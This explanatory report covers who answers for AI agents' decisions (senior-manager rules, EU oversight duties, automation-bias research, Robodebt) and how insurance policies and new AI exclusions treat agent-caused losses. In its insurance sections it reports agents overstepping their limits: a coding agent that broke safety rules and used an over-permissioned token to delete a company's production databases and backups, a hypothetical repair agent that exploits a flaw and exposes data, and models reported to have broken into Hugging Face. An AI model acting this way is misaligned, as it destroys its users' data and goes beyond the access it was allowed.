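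Firms do not have to create a separate senior manager post for AI, and the regulators told Parliament that they saw no need for one. Attention therefore tends to fall on the chief operations officer, who usually runs technology, and on the chief risk officer. But the manager in charge of claims or complaints is also responsible for the AI tools used in that area, and Addleshaw Goddard doubts that such a manager could avoid responsibility by blaming the IT department.

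The nearest precedent involved an ordinary computer system. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check a supplier's assurances that the supplier was ready. A manager who relies on the vendor's own test results when deploying an agent could face the same criticism.

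Addleshaw Goddard also describes a harder case. A senior manager approves an AI tool that tested well, after hearing that it will sometimes fail in ways nobody can yet prevent. Customers now get an answer in two days instead of a month. In 95% of cases the outcome is the same as before, and in the other 5% the tool fails badly. Under its guidance, the FCA looks for "personal culpability", meaning conduct that was deliberate or below a reasonable standard. Addleshaw Goddard thinks there are strong arguments that this manager isn't culpable, but considers the point open.

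Whether the manager took reasonable steps probably depends on which period is being examined. If the tool handles 10,000 cases a month, it fails 500 customers in the first month and 6,000 in the first year. The decision to launch looks defensible, but the manager's response to the first few hundred failures is a separate matter. The reasonable-steps test applies to that response much as it would to a badly run call centre.

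Managers have asked for more detail in 2026. In January, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year on the assurance it expects from senior managers. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) records the objection that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand. The FCA replied that it was reasonable to expect managers to understand those systems.

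On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), guidance with examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists governance and accountability among the guidance's three main subjects. On 24 November the FCA published a statement on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers whether they built the system or bought it. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls those risks require in real time and under stress.

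Naming a person as responsible for the agent doesn't establish how much that person must do. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October guidance did little to clarify what the FCA expects. The FCA's vagueness is understandable, because any fixed amount of testing would be excessive for some systems and far too little for others. But managers, even careful ones, may learn whether they did enough only from an enforcement case.

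### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates both the design and the staffing of systems put to "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, dismissal and credit scoring. Article 14 requires the company that builds a system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't list time for the work, although "support" could include it.

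The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people in the loop, who approve each decision, from people on the loop, who monitor and step in, and people over the loop, who set objectives and review overall results. It notes that all three arrangements were designed for a classifier, a program that produces a label or score for a human to read. An agent that dismisses someone may consult the stock count, write the letter and close the payroll record before anyone looks. An overseer who can reverse only the last of these steps has limited control over the decision.

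### Agent owners inside organisations

Most employers aren't banks and have no regulator asking them to name who is responsible. Some appoint agent owners voluntarily, but Wharton, the American business school, found in 2025 that a third of enterprises had no individual accountable for AI, according to IT Pro.

When an agent has an owner, it is often a line manager who already had a full-time job. Gartner's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight* reports that 75% of HR chiefs think their managers are more overwhelmed than ever, and that one manager in four would give up the role if they could. The first figure is only the chiefs' opinion of their managers' workload, and Gartner sells advice to those chiefs. Still, it sensibly recommends that companies consider the number of agents in a team and how freely they act, as well as the number of employees, and give managers explicit time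 and authority to oversee the agents.

A register entry that gives only the owner's name is of little use. If an agent is paying the wrong suppliers at three in the morning, somebody needs to know who the owner's deputy is and whether the owner or the deputy can cut off the agent's access to the bank account.

### What the named person needs

*The Mills Review* (Sheldon Mills, 2026), which the FCA commissioned, concludes that firms will have to specify what a person "in the loop" does, what information they see and when they can intervene, not just say that the person is there. Mills expects the senior managers regime to work well while AI assists or advises. He sees more difficulty when people only approve what AI has prepared, and the most when they merely observe, because meaningful human control then becomes hard to demonstrate.

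Philosophers have a related test, called tracing, under which responsibility for what a system did requires a human who understood the system and could influence it. In an office, that person needs knowledge, competence, authority and time.

An insurance employee who approves an agent's refusals of claims, for example, needs to know what information the agent can use, including whether it can read handwritten notes. She also needs the claimant's documents as well as the agent's summary. She must be able to judge a claim herself, a skill she may lose after two years of only checking. She needs authority to reject a refusal, and to halt the agent if she sees the same mistake five times, without having to justify the delay to someone whose bonus depends on speed. If she lacks any of these, it would be unfair to blame her for a bad refusal. Blaming her would also do little good, because the next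 approver would be just as likely to approve one.

Time is the easiest condition to check. If the employee has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, if she takes no breaks and does nothing else. If a proper review takes six minutes, she can do only 80 a day, and the company needs five reviewers.

She could instead spend ten seconds on each of 340 routine cases, which leaves about seven minutes for each of the other 60. Many organisations do something like this, and it works if they choose the right 60. If they choose the cases where the agent reports low confidence, the mistakes where it reports high confidence get only ten seconds of review.

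Actual review can be far quicker than 72 seconds. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program flagged mismatches between test and diagnosis, and the doctors signed off the refusals in batches, so every refusal had a doctor's name on it. Cigna disputed the account and said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine, low-cost tests.

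### How well people check AI decisions

People who do have time can still miss errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem that the system didn't flag.

Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested the first kind in hiring. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from simulated AI systems, some of which favoured one racial group. Participants who saw no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose candidates from each group at equal rates. Those who saw biased recommendations followed the bias up to 90% of the time.

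Training doesn't reliably prevent people from being misled by an AI's errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half of the doctors saw AI advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the other half saw advice without errors. The doctors who saw the errors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85%.

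Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI system's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 46% correctly.

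The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. Approval screens risk the same effect, because "approve" is often one click while "reject" opens a form. Telling people to look things up is not enough either. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them, even when those answers were wrong.

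Other results are more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants identified something, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answers. The rate of switching to a wrong answer was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts do realistic work, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about and had no reason to care about.

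Approvers in a company should therefore do better than online volunteers if they know the work and have a reason to care. But the radiologists were experts at a familiar task, and even the best of them were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. They may have been less careful because no patient was waiting for their answer, but an approver may also be less careful by the 300th refusal of the day.

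A few remedies have support. People rely less on wrong advice if they decide before seeing it, as they did in the West Point study, although this loses much of the time saved. Explanations help when checking the output is easier than doing the task from scratch, but can otherwise make over-reliance worse. Accountability can also help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy, which is probably the best evidence for naming someone at all.

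An organisation can also test how well its approvers catch errors by planting some, as airport security managers do when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. Suppose the agent issues 400 refusals a day, 2% of them wrong, and the employee catches 120 of 160 planted errors over a month. If the planted errors resemble the real ones, she catches 75% of the eight wrong refusals each day and lets about two through. The company can then decide whether that is acceptable, but it can't reasonably claim that such an error was unforeseen if one leads to a court case.

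### Blame for the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude had just over four minutes to understand what was happening. Much of the later discussion concerned the pilots' mistakes. Prosecutors likewise charged the safety driver, and not the company, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

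An approver who has 72 seconds for each case could easily be blamed for decisions they had little control over. An outsider could check whether an approver has real control by asking when they last stopped the agent and what happened next. If nobody can remember an occasion, either the agent makes very few mistakes or the approval is only a formality.

The deadliest recent case of this issue is military, and much of it remains unclear. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes how Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds or less, although many teams may have worked in parallel.

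Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir denies there is any evidence of a fault in its software. Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played. Knowing that a human makes the final decision explains very little until investigators publish what the people who approved the target saw and how long they had.

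### Whether anyone is responsible

Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed, while the philosopher Andreas Matthias worried that there might be no right person to blame. His paper *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that we hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about what it will do and can control it. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, and then nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

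The usual reply is that someone chose to deploy the system. That person may not have foreseen this error, but knew or should have known that the system would make some errors, and decided how much it could do unsupervised. Owners of large dogs are likewise responsible for bites they didn't predict. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), adds that any gap in responsibility would result from human choices about design and responsibility, which people could make differently.

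The reply is convincing if accountability means explaining a decision and answering for it. A manager can explain why she gave an agent access to payroll. The reply is less convincing for blame, because twelve people can each make a reasonable choice about the model, the permissions or the testing and together produce a terrible decision for which none of them deserves punishment. An organisation can still decide in advance which of them will have to explain such a decision, and give that person the power to change the others' choices.

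### What happened to the officials behind Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually good test of the reply because it used no machine learning and its method was easy to understand. From 2015 to 2019 the government used an automated rule to find people it believed had been overpaid benefits. The rule spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half therefore appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no work. The government sent such people a debt notice unless they could prove otherwise. It raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against more than 430,000 people.

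A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law didn't permit this use of averaged income, but the proposal that went to the Cabinet left out both the averaging and the need to change the law. Holmes found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Campbell had told the commission that the omission was an oversight. Holmes also found that Scott Morrison, who was the minister at the time and later became prime minister, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

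Colleen Taylor, who worked on individual cases in the department, recognised that the scheme was producing false debts and warned her superiors, but she had no power to stop it. The people who could have stopped it didn't ask the questions whose answers would have obliged them to.

The consequences were slow and uneven. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. Campbell accounted for twelve of the breaches, but she had already resigned, and the commission could not penalise people who had left. Those still employed received penalties such as fines and reprimands. The national anti-corruption body declined in June 2024 to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025 after its inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict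 of interest. After legal action by victims, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay them another A$475 million in compensation, on top of refunds and an earlier settlement of A$112 million.

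## Which insurance pays, and what policies now exclude

The Australian government could compensate Robodebt's victims from public funds, but a company that owes compensation for its AI agent's decision usually hopes that an insurer will pay. Whether the insurer pays depends on the wording of several policies, most of which insurers drafted with human managers in mind.

### Six policies and their triggers

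A large employer may hold six kinds of insurance that could pay for a manager's mistake. Each has a trigger, the event that must happen before the insurer owes anything. Policy wording differs between insurers, so the table gives typical terms.

| Policy | Typical trigger | Does an AI agent's act meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | An "occurrence", meaning an accident, that causes bodily injury or property damage | Usually, because the company itself is insured |
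| Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | A claim that the company made a careless error in its services to a customer | Usually, if the agent was serving a customer |
| Directors' and officers' | A claim against an "insured person", such as a director, for a wrongful act in that role | No, but a director's failure to supervise the agent can |
| Employment practices | A worker's or applicant's claim for wrongful dismissal, discrimination or similar | Usually, because the claim is against the employer |
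| Crime | Theft by an "employee", or certain frauds by outsiders | Not as employee theft; for fraud it depends on who must have been deceived |
| Cyber | A security failure such as "unauthorised access"; in some policies, also a system failure without an attacker | Doubtful if the agent used access the company gave it |

An insurer can't normally refuse a general liability, professional liability or employment practices claim merely because no employee made the decision. The stockroom worker's claim, for example, would go to the same insurer either way. *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, advice to policyholders from the law firm Jones Day, takes a similar view of discrimination by an AI hiring tool.

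But these policies pay claimants only what the company owes them. The driver in the warehouse may not be able to prove that a careful company was at fault for its agent's mistake. The general liability insurer would then pay the company's lawyers, and the driver would get nothing.

An insurer could also dispute whether the harm was an "occurrence", meaning an accident. A manager who orders pallets stacked too high acts deliberately, but the collapse is still an accident if she didn't expect it to hurt anyone. An AI agent has no expectations that a court would recognise, so the court would probably consider what the company's staff expected. If they had seen the agent's stacks collapse six times and left the agent running, the insurer could reasonably argue that the seventh collapse was not an accident.

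Crime insurance depends most heavily on a human wrongdoer. Standard American forms define an employee as a natural person whom the company pays and can direct. If a clerk steals £2 million, the insurer pays up to the policy limit, but an AI agent that sends the same sum to the wrong account by mistake is not an employee and has not committed theft.

Cover for fraud by outsiders is less clear. In 2024 criminals used deepfake video calls to impersonate executives of Arup, a British engineering firm, and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer HK$200 million (about $25 million). Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, writes that such a claim could involve crime, cyber and social-engineering cover, with a likely dispute over whether the transfer was voluntary. Some fraud policies apply only when a false instruction misleads an employee, so the company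 might have had no cover if the criminals had instead deceived an AI payment agent with a forged invoice.

Some losses are uninsured whether a person or an AI agent causes them. If a purchasing manager orders £80,000 of forklifts that the company doesn't need, none of the six policies will normally pay for the bad bargain. The same is true if an agent places the order, so the lack of cover isn't a gap that AI created.

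Even when a company has cover, its insurers may disagree about which of them should pay. The legal claim usually determines which policy applies, not the technology, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*. Suppose an AI recruitment agent favours one group of applicants and emails the medical details of the others to a stranger. The discrimination claim falls under employment practices insurance, and the privacy claim falls under cyber insurance. If investors sue because the company had boasted about the agent's fairness, that claim falls under directors' and officers' insurance. The company pays a separate excess on each policy.

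### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. The backups were also lost, and the most recent surviving copy was three months old. Nobody had attacked the company. According to Salangsang's opinion piece *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), the agent broke safety rules and used an API token, a kind of password for software, with too many permissions.

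A company in that position would get little from most of its policies. Nobody was physically injured, and standard American general liability forms don't count electronic data as tangible property, so deleting it isn't property damage. The crime policy wouldn't apply because nobody stole anything. Directors' and officers' insurance would matter only if someone, probably an investor, sued over how the company was run.

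Professional liability insurance is more promising. Customers who sued over lost records or an outage could argue that the company was careless to give an agent such a powerful token, which is an ordinary claim about a human mistake. But this insurance mainly pays for claims by others, so the company would still have to rebuild its data at its own expense.

The company would therefore turn to its cyber policy, where cover depends largely on the meaning of "unauthorised access". The insurer could argue that the access was authorised because the token was valid. The company could reply that permission to enter a system isn't permission to destroy it, and that the agent broke its rules. Many policies cover an employee who misuses a valid password, but an agent isn't an employee. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington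 think tank CSIS, reports that a post-mortem on a later incident included advice for security chiefs to check how their policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

Salangsang concludes that a cyber policy may not be triggered when a company's own agent deletes records with valid credentials. That seems right for policies limited to security failures, but probably too pessimistic for those that also cover system failure, meaning an unplanned outage without an attacker. Many insurers now sell this extension, and some include cover for mistakes by the people operating the system. A company with this extension would have a much better claim for lost income and data recovery, although the insurer might still dispute whether an agent's deletion counts as an operating mistake.

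### Silent cover

These disputes arise because, until recently, most policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI. Such insurance is called silent cover, and it may or may not pay for a loss AI caused. It often favours the policyholder, because courts tend to read exclusions narrowly and expect insurers to write them clearly. It also leaves the insurer with a risk it never priced. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

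A July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. AIUC certifies and insures agents, so it gains if companies distrust their existing policies. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. The exact figure is somewhat doubtful, because insurers that don't ask customers about agents can't measure their own exposure. But most of the exposure must be in ordinary policies, since few companies have bought any other kind of cover.

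Silent cover ends at different times in different policies because policies differ in what must happen during the policy period, as Zorz (2026) explains in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, an interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich. An occurrence policy applies to accidents during that period, whenever the claim arrives. A claims-made policy applies to claims made during that period, even if the mistake happened earlier. General liability insurance is usually occurrence-based, while directors' and officers', professional and employment practices policies are usually claims-made.

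Suppose an AI agent unfairly rejects an applicant in 2026, the employer's insurer adds an AI exclusion when the policy renews in January 2027, and the applicant sues in March. The 2027 policy applies, so the employer has no cover for a decision made when it thought it was insured. If an agent's mistake had injured a driver in 2026, the general liability policy for that year would still apply to a claim made in 2027. An employer that suspects a claim is coming can often protect itself by notifying its insurer before renewal.

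### What the new exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that many American insurers use. Three optional ISO endorsements, or amendments to a policy's terms, took effect in January 2026. Each adds an exclusion, a clause that removes coverage for certain losses arising out of generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from the Big "I", an association of insurance agents, describes what each endorsement excludes.

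| Endorsement | Cover it changes | Losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability, coverages A and B | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability, coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation, invasion of privacy and the misuse of someone else's advertising ideas, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. "Completed operations" means finished work, such as a roof that leaks after the builder has left.

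The endorsements define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". This definition clearly covers an agent built on a language model, but not a program that follows fixed rules. It may also cover a model that only scores job applicants, because an insurer could argue that a score is a response.

These forms change nothing for most of the decisions discussed so far, because general liability insurance didn't cover the lost income of a dismissed worker or a rejected applicant even before them. They do matter for the injured driver. If the warehouse company's insurer has added CG 40 47, it can refuse to pay even after the driver proves that the company was careless. He may then have a judgment against a small company that can't pay it.

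The words "arising out of" could make an exclusion very broad. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, describes a hypothetical case in which an error in an AI-assisted drawing leads to a structural failure. The insurer might refuse the claim even though staff had reviewed and approved the drawing, so human approval that satisfies an employment law may still not preserve the insurance.

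Nobody knows yet how courts will read these words. The trade magazine Carrier Management quotes Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, as saying that there has been no leading case. Courts that read exclusions narrowly may well apply them only when the use of AI was more than incidental.

The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. That extends beyond generative AI and plainly includes a tool that scores applicants.

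Because of the word "alleged", an accusation might be enough to remove cover, even if no AI was involved. The phrase "any person or entity" could extend the exclusion to a supplier's AI or a fraudster's. Carrier Management reports that the exclusion also applies to the company's own AI policies and procedures. A claim that directors never asked for a report on their AI agents could therefore be excluded, even though the failure was entirely human. Fenwick finds similar "absolute" exclusions in employment practices policies. Such an exclusion would affect the stockroom worker's claim far more than the three ISO endorsements would.

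### How widespread the exclusions are

The widely repeated claim that American regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI comes from a 23 April 2026 report by The Information, a technology news site. The CSIS paper cites that report, as does PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants.

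The figure is a share of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, not a share of policies. State regulators mainly check that insurers are solvent and treat consumers fairly, and they don't generally tell insurers which risks to accept, so a high approval rate isn't very surprising. An insurer may also never use its approval. CSIS notes that AIG obtained the option to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to do so.

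In a more detailed count, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions filed up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, Rosanes reports. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. These are also filings, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states would presumably account for 40 of them. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO endorsements, told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

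CSIS describes a grid, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of corporate insurance. The grid marks 90 of its 112 cells "excluded", which CSIS presents as a picture of insurers' retreat from AI risks. That figure needs careful interpretation, because most of the cells would probably show no cover for human mistakes either. Employment practices policies, for example, have never covered patent disputes, whoever caused them.

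Some insurance executives oppose blanket exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh, like other brokers, does better when there is cover to sell. Chubb is among the companies that sought exclusions, but its chief executive, Evan Greenberg, thinks the industry can approach AI as it approached earlier emerging risks (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*).

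### Cyber insurers take a different course

Cyber insurers mostly still cover AI-related incidents. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), an August report by Reuters journalists, found that MSIG, QBE, Beazley and others were reviewing their wording, mostly to clarify how existing terms apply to AI rather than to add exclusions. QBE said its cyber policies still cover losses when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. On 2 December, the cyber insurer Coalition announced endorsements that expand and affirm its AI cover, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026).

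That helps most when AI assists an attacker, because the policy already covers attacks, and less when the company's own agent does the damage. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. No hacker is involved, and the company had authorised the agent's initial access.

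Cyber insurers are also discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a failure in a single model causes losses at many organisations at once. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may classify as a non-cyber event. CSIS reports that Verisk confirmed on 10 July that ISO was drafting exclusions for agentic AI. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

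A policy may also pay less for an AI claim than its overall limit suggests. A sublimit caps what the insurer will pay for one kind of loss, and Salangsang warns that a company with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 for an AI claim. If the PocketOS deletion had cost $2 million, a company with that sublimit would have had to pay at least $1.5 million itself, even if the insurer agreed that the policy had been triggered.

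### Why copies of one model are hard to insure

Insurers can tolerate uncertain policy wording if they can predict their total losses. That is difficult when policyholders use copies of the same model, because the copies' errors may occur at the same time.

Suppose an insurer sells n similar policies. The yearly loss on each has a standard deviation s, which measures how far the loss typically falls from its average. The losses on any two policies have a correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The standard deviation of the average loss per policy is then

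s × √((1 − r)/n + r)

The formula comes from the variance of the total loss, which is the square of its standard deviation. The individual policies together contribute ns², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different policies contributes rs². Dividing the sum of these contributions by n² gives the variance of the average, and taking the square root gives the formula.

As the insurer sells more policies, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r does not change. With 10,000 policies and unrelated losses, the standard deviation of the average loss is 0.01s, so the insurer can predict its costs very well. At a correlation of 0.01, it is about 0.10s, ten times as much. At 0.1, it is about 0.32s, and selling a million policies instead of 10,000 would barely reduce it.

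Suppose each policy has a 1% chance of a £100,000 claim each year. The expected annual loss per policy is £1,000, with a standard deviation, s, of about £9,950. The insurer should therefore expect to pay £10 million a year across 10,000 policies. The standard deviation of that total is about £1 million if the losses are unrelated, but about £31 million if the correlation between any two policies' losses is 0.1.

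The insurer needs capital for bad years, and its investors want a return on that capital. If it holds enough for a year two standard deviations worse than expected, and investors want 8%, each customer pays about £16 for the capital when losses are unrelated and about £504 when the correlation is 0.1. That correlation raises the premium by roughly 50%, even though the expected loss is the same. Real correlated losses may be worse than in this calculation, because many quiet years tend to be followed by a disaster well beyond two standard deviations.

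Nobody has a good estimate of r for AI agents, and it surely varies with the fault. A model that can't read handwritten notes might cause wrongful refusals at a few hundred insurers but not harm a retailer, while a bad update could disrupt every customer on the same morning. CSIS compares this to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world. It also argues that ordinary cyber losses stay within individual organisations, but the CrowdStrike outage suggests that AI losses and ordinary cyber losses differ only in degree.

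According to Salangsang, an Aon executive told the Financial Times that the insurance industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. An insurer can limit how many users of the same model it covers, if it knows which model each customer uses. It can also exclude widespread events, but this leaves policyholders uninsured for the worst events.

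Governments have sometimes taken on losses of this kind. The United States did so for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and Britain set up a terrorism reinsurance pool in 1993. CSIS wants Congress to prepare something similar for AI, but acknowledges that American nuclear operators run roughly a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes.

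### Insurance written for AI

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI, though the market is small. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered a policy called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a level of performance for a particular system, such as a maximum error rate, and the insurer pays if the system does worse. Suppose a company's invoice agent misfiles 2% of invoices in testing and the policy sets the limit at 3%. If the rate rises to 5%, the company can claim without showing that an intruder, an employee or an accident caused the errors.

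This works well for repeated tasks with answers that someone can check, but poorly for dismissals, because the employer may not learn for a year that a dismissal was unfair. A low error rate can also hide a rare catastrophe. If a coding agent completes 9,999 tasks correctly and deletes the company's databases on the next one, its error rate is 0.01%.

Other insurers cover a wider range of losses. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers poor performance, false output and regulatory violations, with limits of up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover. It combines insurance with audits and certification, built around a safety framework called AIUC-1 (Fortune, 2025). PYMNTS reports that standalone AI policies provide $2 million to $50 million in cover, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

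Insurers offer this cover to different kinds of company. AXA XL's 2024 endorsement covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not users of services such as ChatGPT. Testudo began selling in January 2026. According to Big "I", it planned to cover companies that use a vendor's AI for customer service or internal tasks, but not the vendors. Its policy includes financial loss that AI errors cause to other people, as well as bodily injury and property damage, so it could replace some of the cover that CG 40 47 removes.

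Small companies may find it hard to replace the excluded cover. Trades Coverage found no standalone product for contractors from an admitted insurer, meaning one that a state has licensed and whose policy forms it regulates. Other insurers sell AI cover, but a small builder would have to know about the exclusion before looking for a replacement.

The coverage limits are modest for a large company. By October 2025, OpenAI had reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a summary of the AIUC report, argues that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates on incident data, standards and catastrophe models.

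There is very little public evidence of paid claims, so it is hard to judge what these policies are worth. In a 2026 Gallagher survey, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI. That shows a need for insurance, but not that anyone collected on an AI policy. A cautious buyer should probably check the policy wording against a specific incident, such as the PocketOS deletion, and ask the insurer to confirm in writing which losses it would pay.

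### Whether insurers can enforce safety standards

Supporters of AI insurance hope that it will prevent harm as well as pay for it, as insurance has in other fields. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its codes still influence how buildings are made. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that insurers make sound risk management a condition of full cover instead of excluding AI.

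Insurers could set practical conditions for covering agents. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that, according to the analytics company CyberCube, insurers are examining how much access an agent has, what safeguards apply before it deletes data or makes other major changes, and whether the insured company can detect abnormal behaviour. The PocketOS deletion could have been much less serious if an insurer had insisted on a token with narrower permissions and separate backups. A finance director who would ignore the security team's advice on such safeguards might follow it in return for a premium discount.

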